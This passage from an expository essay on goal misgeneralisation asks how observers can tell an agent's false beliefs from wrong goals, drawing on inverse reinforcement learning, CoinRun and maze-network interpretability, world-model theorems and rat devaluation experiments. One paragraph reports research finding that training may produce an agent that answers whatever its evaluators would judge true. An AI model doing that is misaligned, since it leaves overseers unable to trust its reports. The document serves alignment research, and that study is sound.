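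Theorists usually escape such results by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd splits are among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
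- a planner that takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else.

For the newcomer, these splits describe a woman who refuses from pure habit, one who refuses for the sake of refusing, and one who hates refusing and always does what she hates. Given a program for the policy, each split needs only a few more lines. No split can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. The absurd splits are therefore close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. By the same reasoning, if we reverse the sign of someone's true reward and reverse her planner to match, the new split is about as simple as the true one, so we cannot use simplicity even to determine whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

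Armstrong and Mindermann proved that much, but they only conjecture that the true split is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a true account of human planning would need to be very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular split contains information about whoever made it. The conjecture is plausible, but the proofs don't depend on it.

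The theorem allows very strange planners. Considering only people who maximise expected utility given their own beliefs excludes the woman who always does what she hates, but A and C both remain. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a poker example in which both readings are sane. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The two readings give her opposite wants and opposite beliefs about who will win.

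### Assumptions that restore an answer

One remedy is to watch the agent in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics determines the reward, apart from harmless changes of scale. But this result holds only if the agent behaves optimally, and more environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how the agent goes wrong.

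Another remedy is to infer goals and beliefs together, with a prior on each. In outline, the calculation is

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × P(actions | goal, beliefs)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) presents a fuller version that tracks beliefs over time, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Without that assumption, the priors matter a great deal. Each choice among stakes is as likely under A as under C, so an observer who starts out thinking A three times as likely as C will still think so after a thousand refusals.

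Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, presented a method that uses recorded behaviour to jointly estimate an agent's reward, the real dynamics and the dynamics the agent believes in. They tested it on navigation over a map, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. It recovered the behaviour from fewer demonstrations than two other methods. But they assumed in these experiments that the agent knew the real dynamics, so the results don't show that the method can detect a false belief.

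Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without such a restriction, an observer cannot distinguish a truly high reward from an agent's falsely optimistic beliefs about the dynamics. Their prior favours believed dynamics that fit the recorded transitions, and a single number sets how strongly. They claim only that the prior reduces the ambiguity "to some extent". A strong prior like this would be a mistake for the newcomer, because it assumes she probably knows the true rate of honesty and so attributes her refusals to her values.

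Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoided having to infer goals and beliefs together by starting with tasks whose rewards they already knew. When a person's goal is known, her mistakes are evidence about her beliefs. The method assumes that she acts nearly optimally given her beliefs and that those beliefs stay fixed. It finds the beliefs about the dynamics that best explain her actions, then uses them to infer her goals on new tasks. One known task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target could explain any behaviour. Several tasks with different targets rule this out.

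In simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from agents with false beliefs, while the two-step method inferred accurate ones. Estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When software translated their inputs into actions that would have the effects they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less.

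This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them, since nobody could check the beliefs directly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

### Predicting behaviour after a shift

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model. They assume the model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances of each decision and the resulting utility.

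In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y. In training, X helps 60% of patients and Y helps 40%. The system then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. One internal model predicts that X will now help 80% of patients and Y 20%. Another predicts 40% for X and 80% for Y. Both models match the training data exactly, so we can't tell from the system's behaviour in training which treatment it will choose.

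Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. Here, the observer compares the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. Of all the training patients, 40% had the relevant blood pressure and did well on X. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, so the system might expect any result for them once the drug changes their blood pressure. At worst, X helps only the 40%. At best, Y helps all of the 60%, plus the 20% who had the relevant blood pressure and did well on Y, for a total of 80%. Since 40% is below 80%, the observer can't rule out Y. By the same calculation, he can't rule out X.

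Data from more environments narrow these ranges. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, cannot rule anything out. They also prove that an observer can never tell from the agent's behaviour whether it considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

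All of this assumes the observer can see the agent's true utility. If the agent has learned some other goal with no known relation to the measured one, the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out anything it might do after the shift. If the two goals have a known correlation, past behaviour gives some information, but in the medical example it is not enough to rule out either treatment.

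Suppose the first model is the true one and the system starts prescribing Y. This could be goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system learned the wrong goal in training. But a system with the right goal, and no false belief about the training environment, would also prescribe Y if it had the second model.

### What more observation could decide

Some of these ambiguities exist only because nobody has yet tested the conditions that would resolve them. For example, A and B give different answers when the gain doubles. The original CoinRun levels were ambiguous in the same way.

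A and C make the same choice among any set of stakes, so telling them apart requires another kind of evidence. One could convince them both that 80% of strangers are honest, which would change A's behaviour but not C's, because C already believed it. This test works only if learning the rate doesn't change their values.

The mistaken coin-seeker and the edge-seeker are even harder to tell apart, because the coin-seeker is certain that the coin is at the end and no evidence can change its belief. If it were only 99% sure, enough evidence could. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to alter the agent or examine its internal workings.

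No observation of behaviour can show which of Armstrong and Mindermann's splits is correct, because the policy they start from already covers every situation, including how the person would respond to new evidence. Yet people often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. Those assumptions may be reasonable when applied to other people, but it is less clear that they suit a trained network.

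Asking the agent what it believes doesn't solve the problem, because its answers are also behaviour. Friedl and colleagues show that training may produce an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. As long as the evaluators are right, it answers exactly as an honest agent would. Examining the agent's internals might reveal the difference, just as reading Alice's reasoning would show whether she was after the money or Bob. But this would work only if separate parts of the agent correspond to beliefs and goals.

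## Whether a trained policy has beliefs and goals to tell apart

A programmer can write a chess program with the rules of the game in one file and the scoring of positions in another. Nobody builds this separation into a network trained by reward alone. Training adjusts millions of numbers together and keeps changes that raise the reward, whether they improve a prediction or strengthen a preference. The network may end up with something like a belief and something like a goal, or with a single mechanism that functions as both.

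### What would count as a split

Let π(*G*, *B*) again be the policy that best serves goal *G* given beliefs *B*. Three tests help show whether an agent has a goal and beliefs that are separate from each other.

An agent passes the test of *separate change* if someone can alter its beliefs without altering its goal, or the reverse, and its behaviour changes as π predicts. The newcomer passes if reliable figures about her neighbours raise her *p* and she then trusts her neighbours, without liking strangers any more than before.

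The test of *reuse* is whether one belief serves several goals. If the newcomer thinks that 30% of strangers are honest, her estimate should affect whether she lends a tool, what she tells her son about hitchhiking, and how she would bet on the return of a lost wallet. If she is wary only about lending tools, she may just have a habit of refusing to lend them.

A policy passes the *prediction* test if splitting it into beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a list of habits does. Ten goals and ten sets of beliefs combine into 100 policies. Describing these policies as habits takes 100 separate lists, while describing them as goals and beliefs takes only the 20 parts and a rule for combining them. The observer has to test the split on situations he did not use to fit it, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, some split always fits the behaviour already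 observed.

An agent can pass one test and fail another. If describing the agent as having beliefs and goals predicts its behavior, the description is useful. For diagnosis, it matters more whether the agent's beliefs and goals can be changed separately, because that shows there is a belief to correct.

### Four designs

Some agents have separate beliefs and goals by construction, such as a planner with a separate world model and reward function. If an engineer replaces the reward function, the planner pursues the new goal using everything it already knew. A mistake in the world model is a false belief, and a mistake in the reward function is a wrong goal. Beliefs and goals can be less clearly separated in learned planners. The game-playing system MuZero searches using a learned model, but it learns that model by predicting rewards, values and its own moves, so the model may leave out whatever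 was irrelevant to the old goal.

A *successor representation* stores something between a full model and a habit. For each state *s*, it records how often the agent expects to visit every other state *s′* in future, usually counting later visits for less. Call this number *M*(*s*, *s′*), and let *R*(*s′*) be the reward for being in *s′*. The value of *s* is then

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*), summed over states *s′*

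Suppose a robot stands at a junction where the left corridor leads to the kitchen and the right one to the garden. If only the kitchen carries a reward, the robot goes left. If its owner moves the reward to the garden, changing *R* is enough to send it right. If builders instead swap the corridors, *M* is out of date, and the robot goes left into the garden even though the reward is still in the kitchen.

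The separation is incomplete, because *M* counts visits under the policy the robot followed while learning *M*. If the left corridor also leads to a pantry that the robot never entered, *M* records no visits there. If the reward then moves to the pantry, the robot has no reason to go left, because its predictions still reflect its old goal.

Whether a mistake looks like a wrong goal or a false belief also depends on how the designers define the agent's states. If a CoinRun agent's states record just its location, it can store "the coin is at the right-hand end" only as a high reward for that place, so its mistake about the coin looks like a wrong goal. If the states also record whether the agent is touching a coin, the same mistake appears in *M* as a false prediction about what happens at the right-hand end.

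The remaining two designs are model-free policies with no separate component for rewards. A *recurrent* policy carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next, so earlier events can change what it does later even though its weights stay fixed. A *feedforward* policy computes each action from its current input alone.

The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were feedforward. Such an agent can react to a coin on the screen but keeps no record of it once it has scrolled out of view. The agent therefore can't learn while playing a level that the coins there are in unusual places. If it expects a coin at the end, that expectation is in its weights, and only further training or direct editing can remove it.

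### How training can build in a prior

A recurrent policy can learn to learn. Imagine an agent that trains in thousands of towns, each with its own rate of honesty. In each town it watches strangers deal with other people and then decides whether to trust one. Suppose the rates average 30% and vary in such a way that the best starting point is equivalent to having already seen ten strangers, three of them honest. After watching *n* more strangers, *k* of them honest, its best estimate under Bayes' rule is

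(3 + *k*) / (10 + *n*)

If eight of the first ten strangers in a new town are honest, the estimate rises to 11/20, or 0.55, above the newcomer's threshold of 0.5. Nobody programs this formula, but training favours whatever use of memory earns the most across all the towns, and no rule earns more on average than acting on this estimate.

Researchers call this procedure *meta-training*. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian agents and had a similar computational structure, in that one kind could approximately simulate the other. The similar structure is evidence that such an agent's memory functions as a belief, whereas matching behaviour alone could have come from an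 unrelated rule.

The same process can produce an agent that never updates. If exactly 30% of strangers were honest in every training town, watching strangers would never improve the agent's estimate, so it would have no reason to learn to do it. In a town where eight in ten strangers are honest, it would still act as if three in ten were. The coin's position likewise didn't vary across CoinRun's original levels. An ideal Bayesian whose prior matched those levels exactly would be completely certain of the coin's position, just as the mistaken coin-seeker is.

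Training can also give an agent an attitude to uncertainty. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), ordinary meta-training produces agents that respond only to the average return and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain they were. The researchers changed the training to produce agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Such an agent might refuse to deal with strangers even if its estimate of their honesty was right and its goal was ordinary. Anyone comparing a belief explanation with a goal explanation therefore also has to allow for caution.

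Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain how ordinary training on a limited number of levels can make an agent overconfident. Those levels are consistent with many possible environments, and in a new level the agent can't be sure which one it faces. Even a game that shows everything on the screen therefore becomes a problem with hidden information, which they call an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process). In one of their examples, an agent must keep guessing what object a picture shows until it is right. It can memorise the answers for the training pictures. On a new picture, an agent that always gives the answer it rates most likely may repeat the same mistake indefinitely, while one that remembers its guesses can try the next most likely answer. An agent without memory does better if it varies its guesses at random. The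 goal is the same in all these cases, so the failure comes from acting on a guess as if it were certain.

### What competence proves about beliefs

An agent may learn a world model even if nobody designed it to have one. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from predictive models of dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it narrowly to mean estimates, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

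Their theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The environment must be finite and fully visible, offer at least two actions and have fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. An observer can then work out each transition probability *P* from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

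√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.01 when *n* is 5,001.

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. The agent must try the same action many times, and its first move commits it to getting either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. A competent agent picks the more likely option. The observer raises *k* until the agent's choice switches, which shows roughly how many successes to expect, and divides that number by the number of tries to estimate *P*. He could similarly ask the newcomer whether she would rather bet that more than 30 of the next 100 strangers are honest, or that at most 30 are.

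To resolve the ambiguity between beliefs and values this way, an observer needs to know the agent's goal, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues it competently. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of these to find the third, so none of them helps an observer who has only the policy.

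The theorem's procedure also recovers the true dynamics, because an agent that can achieve all those goals cannot be far wrong about its environment. An agent that fails after a shift doesn't meet this condition in the new environment. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, right or wrong. This could reveal an outdated prior, but only if we already assume that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it.

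In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models' average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals. However, a second theorem shows that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about its environment if it pursues only immediate results. The main theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the model its policy encodes. Pursuing many goals in one environment takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments, so having such a model doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with a distribution shift.

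*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. For agents that may randomise, δ must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

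The extension to hidden states is less informative than it sounds, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The bets are about the hidden states, and after the first move the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, so it may win without knowing that it has won. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

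The CoinRun agent is outside all of these results. It receives no goal as an input, and it trained on only one task.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Other researchers look for beliefs inside the network, often with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity. People also use probes on language models.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent, model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid and one wrong push can make the level impossible. They used probes of the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if at all. Probes given only the board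 did much worse, so the network had probably computed this information itself. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it more time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also used probes to predict a network's future moves, and tested them on hard levels that a player can't solve greedily.

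Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity to represent "never" on the short route and a step along the long one. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent then took the long route, with ranges across the network's three layers.

| What the researchers redirected | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
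|---|---|---|
| The player | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

This is strong evidence that a model-free agent can plan. The agent also adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, as it should if it is tracking the facts. But having a plan does not show that the agent has beliefs separate from its goals, because an arrow on a square is both a prediction of where the box will go and an intention to push it there. Writing "never" on the short route might make the agent treat the route as blocked, or it might make the agent averse to a route it knows is open. It would take the long way round in either case. The agent had only ever had one task, so the researchers could not check whether it would use the same representation for another goal.

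### Steering the maze network

A network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes shows the difficulty more clearly. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that in new mazes the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes where the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. Predictions based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for walking distance.

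Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The same results would also fit a network that has one goal, getting the cheese, and an outdated expectation that the cheese is in the corner, which it corrects only when the cheese is close by.

The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that track the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage, often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers also replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

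The paper calls these channels representations of a goal. Yet raising the activation makes the network behave as if the cheese were somewhere else, and in a person we would call that creating a false belief. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if it could not perceive the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. This result fits a belief slightly better, because someone who already knows where the cheese is learns nothing from being told again, but a desire already at full strength would give the same result.

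If the network had also learned to avoid cheese on request, and the same channels guided it both towards and away from the cheese, we could reasonably say that those channels represented where the cheese was. But this network uses the cheese's position only to move towards the cheese, so "the cheese is here" and "go here" are equivalent for it.

### Preferences that predict new choices

Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young studied goals rather than beliefs in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents, each to find an object with a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents a second time, with a red or black goal object, which produced 96 more agents. To measure each agent's preferences, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent played 100 episodes with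 each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses X over Y) = σ(score of X − score of Y)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this rule, an agent that picks X over Y 73% of the time, and Y over Z 73% of the time, should pick X over Z about 88% of the time. Nothing in training required such consistency, since the agents had trained with only one object in the maze. Even so, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Twenty-four scores therefore do most of the work of 276 separate habits, so the agents do well on the test of prediction.

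Preferences from the first stage also survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level. If that level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a blue cross gives "blue" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the second goal is a red cross, "cross" already provides 0.5, so training adds only 0.25 each to "red" and "cross". "Cross" ends at 0.75 and "red" at 0.25, while "blue" stays at 0.5. The agent should therefore prefer a blue object to an otherwise identical red one, even though its latest training rewarded red. The full model also allows some features to be more noticeable than others. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that left out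 the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the results are better evidence that early goals persist than that their order matters.

All the agents had the same kind of network and trained in the same kind of maze, each from a single random seed. The scores may also reflect beliefs. An agent that picks crosses may value them, or it may expect reward from them because they used to provide it, and its choices between pairs of objects cannot distinguish the two. Brown and Young took some inspiration from psychological models of how animals learn associations, in which a strong response to a signal reflects an expectation.

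### The CoinRun agent's two halves

The CoinRun agent's designers did build in a division of sorts between two trained components. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates the reward still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the actor had been pursuing the states with the highest estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

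The researchers describe this as two different proxy goals, moving right for the actor and reaching the wall for the critic. But the critic's output is a prediction, which makes it the nearest thing the agent has to a belief about reward. In levels where the coin has moved, the prediction is wrong because it fits the old levels, like the newcomer's estimate of strangers. This outdated prediction does not cause the agent's failure, because after training the actor chooses its moves without using the critic's estimates. The agent would still run past the coin even if someone corrected them.

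The permeable wall also counts against one version of the mistaken coin-seeker, because an agent that expected to find the coin beside the wall should have stayed there. The experiment doesn't rule out every belief explanation, since an agent that expected the coin further to the right would have gone through. Still, the simplest description of the actor is that it moves right and gets past whatever is in the way. This is closer to a skilled habit than to a desire for the end of the level or a belief about coins.

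### Two views of what beliefs are

Philosophers disagree about what would make such a description true. On an *interpretationist* view, associated with Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. We can predict many of a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, even if we know nothing about its circuits. Measures of goal-directedness apply the same idea, for instance by comparing agents with devices or testing whether a set of scores predicts new choices.

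A common worry about interpretationism is that it makes beliefs too easy to attribute. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. An interpretationist can reply that this fit predicts the policy's behavior no better than calling it random, and so doesn't justify attributing beliefs and goals to the policy.

This view has more difficulty when two descriptions predict behaviour equally well. An interpretationist can still tell Persons A and C apart by counting their responses to persuasion as behaviour, but a feedforward CoinRun agent can't be persuaded. If the edge-seeker and the mistaken coin-seeker were both feedforward networks that made the same move on every possible screen, an interpretationist would have to say that they were the same kind of agent described in two ways.

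On a *representational* view, which Jerry Fodor defended, beliefs and desires are internal states with different causal roles. Two agents that always make the same moves can therefore have different beliefs, and the difference may show when someone edits or retrains them. This view gives researchers a reason to look inside networks, and it explains why A and C differ even before anyone tries to persuade them.

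Its weakness is that networks may not contain states with such distinct roles. The cheese channels could represent either a fact or a target. A probe may also detect information the network never uses, which is why Bush and colleagues had to intervene as well. A strict version would also leave open whether people have beliefs until neuroscientists found the right states in their brains.

We can diagnose a failure without choosing between these views. The amended definition of goal misgeneralisation depends on what an agent would do with correct beliefs and the same goal. If someone can correct the agent's beliefs, by giving it evidence or editing its network, and observe what it does, both sides can accept the answer.

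### Which systems have an answer

By this standard, the question has a definite answer for a planner with a separate world model and reward function, and for most adults, who can learn a new fact and use it for many purposes. For other systems the answer is partial or missing:

| System | Does the question have an answer? |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | Mostly, but its predictions retain traces of old goals, and the choice of states affects what counts as a belief |
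| Meta-trained recurrent policy | Partly: it can have beliefs about things that varied in training, but may have only fixed responses to things that never did |
| Sokoban agent | Partly: it has plans that respond to the facts, but nobody has separated its predictions from its intentions |
| Maze agents | Partly: they have stable preferences, but these may include expectations of reward |
| Feedforward CoinRun agent | Not on present evidence |

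The answer for CoinRun could change if researchers found a representation of the coin's expected position that the actor used. The answer may also be clear for one fact and not for another within the same network. A meta-trained agent might keep a running estimate of how honest strangers are, because honesty varied between training towns, but always turn left at the market, because the bank was on the left in every one. If it refused to trust someone, we could ask whether its estimate was outdated, but if it walked past a bank on the right, it might have no belief about banks to correct.

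## Tests that separate beliefs from goals

A researcher who can change what an agent believes without changing what it wants, or the reverse, can find out which of the two caused a failure. The procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the agent is still competent in the new environment.
2. Write down both hypotheses, and what each predicts for every change that follows.
3. Change only the information. Give the agent the true facts and leave the value of every outcome alone.
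4. Change only the value of the outcome. Make it more or less worth having and leave the facts alone.
5. Before drawing a conclusion, check that the agent received each change and could use it.

The first step is to check that the agent knows what its actions lead to. In the task in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, people tilt a vending machine left or right with a joystick to get two different outcomes. They must answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt gives which outcome before the researchers reduce one outcome's value. Without this check, someone who had never learned the difference would seem not to care about it. An agent that fails the check may still have a wrong goal, since a wrong goal may itself lead to a capability failure, as Hadshar notes. For example, a newcomer who never wanted to deal with strangers may never have learned how people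 do business locally.

The predictions have to come before the changes because anyone can find an explanation afterwards.

### Information for one woman, a machine for the other

Persons A and B both value trusting a stranger at −0.4 when the stakes are equal. A underestimates how often strangers are honest (*p* = 0.3, *c* = 0), while B knows the true rate but is strongly averse to betrayal (*p* = 0.8, *c* = 5).

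First, someone they both believe tells them the true rate is 0.8. A now values trusting at 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so she trusts. B has learned nothing new and stays at −0.4.

Next, a machine replaces the stranger and either pays the gain or keeps the stake, at the odds each woman believed at the start. Losing to a machine is not a betrayal, so *c* disappears. A values the machine at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and still refuses, while B values it at 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and accepts. Experiments on betrayal aversion make a similar comparison between people and chance.

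The machine must use the odds each woman already expects. If it paid out 80% of the time and A knew this, she would accept too, because the researcher would have changed both her probability and the source of the risk. He does not need to ask the women for their odds if the machine picks a past dealing at random from the town's records and repeats its result. A will then expect it to pay out 30% of the time, and B 80%.

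Psychologists call this crossed pattern a *double dissociation*, and it is much stronger evidence than either result alone. If the researcher gave only the information, B's refusal could mean that she has unusual values, ignored him, or refuses everything out of habit. Accepting the machine shows that she can change her behaviour. A might have started trusting strangers just to please the researcher, but then she would probably have accepted the machine too. The crossed results also rule out the idea that B is simply more reluctant than A, since A should then have accepted anything that B accepted.

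Two more women show why it also helps to make both changes at once. Person D slightly underestimates honesty and slightly dislikes betrayal (*p* = 0.55, *c* = 0.5). Person E has Person A's belief and Person B's dislike of betrayal (*p* = 0.3, *c* = 5).

| Person | At first | Told the rate is 0.8 | Machine at her own odds | Machine, and told the rate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
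| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| D | −0.125 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| E | −3.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Either change alone is enough for D but not for E. If the researcher stopped after the two separate tests, E would seem to be acting out of habit. Asking how much each woman would pay to get out of a dealing would also reveal E's problem, because either change alone reduces that amount from 3.9 to 0.4.

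The value test works only if it changes the value the researcher suspects. A woman who hates losing money to anyone or anything would refuse the machine too.

### Devaluation and degradation in rats

Experimental psychologists have used the same logic on animals for decades. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, define an action as goal-directed if it draws on both knowledge of what the action causes and the value of the result. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these requirements the *belief criterion* and the *desire criterion*.

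*Outcome devaluation* tests for desire. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. Experiments like this usually create the aversion by letting the rats eat the food and then making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats were later allowed to press the lever but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

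The control group had also acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite or an unpleasant experience in the laboratory can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson later checked that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food during the test was just as important, because if pressing had produced food the rats now found disgusting, even a rat that didn't know what the lever did could have learned to stop. Without food, the rats had to combine what they remembered about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

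In a later, milder method described by Griffiths and colleagues, Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then let them eat as much as they wanted of one food. In a test without food, the rats preferred the action that had earned the other food.

*Contingency degradation* tests for belief. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 20% of the intervals in which it presses a lever and in none of the others. If the experimenter starts giving it pellets in 20% of the intervals without a press too, the pellets are still food, but pressing no longer makes getting one more likely. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets, and then gave them one of the two rewards whether or not they worked for it. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that reward, but not on the other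 action.

Free food could also make the rats value that food less by filling them up, so degradation might change more than their information. Griffiths and colleagues report that damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, makes rats less sensitive to devaluation but not to degradation. This suggests that degradation does not work only by making the food less attractive, since the damage should then have weakened both effects.

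### How a habit fails both tests

A habit depends on the situation before the action, not on the action's outcome. A rat that presses a lever from habit will keep pressing when it no longer wants the food, or when the food comes whether or not it presses. Balleine reports in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that actions are sensitive to both kinds of change early in training but become insensitive to both with continued practice.

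According to Balleine, rats pressing from habit quickly switch back to goal-directed control when pressing brings something unpleasant. He compares this to a driver who drives without much thought until she sees a police car in her mirror. A person who knows she is being tested may also start to deliberate, so a test can suppress the habit it is meant to find.

Researchers have also struggled to reproduce the shift from action to habit in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments between 2011 and 2016 in which extensive practice failed to make people's behaviour more habitual. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found a similar problem with a version of the degradation test in which responding prevents the reward. If a person's behaviour does not change in either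 test, that is therefore weaker evidence of habit than it would be for a rat, and a researcher should look for other signs, such as whether the person responds too quickly to have weighed the odds.

### Changing the reward or the route

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, adapted this kind of test to distinguish several ways in which people might store what they have learned. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Suppose that one goes from a castle to a bridge to a lake, which pays $10, and the other from a tower to a gate to a field, which pays $1. In the second phase, the sequences start at the bridge and the gate, with one of two changes:

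- In *reward revaluation*, the bridge still leads to the lake and the gate to the field, but the lake now pays $1 and the field $10.
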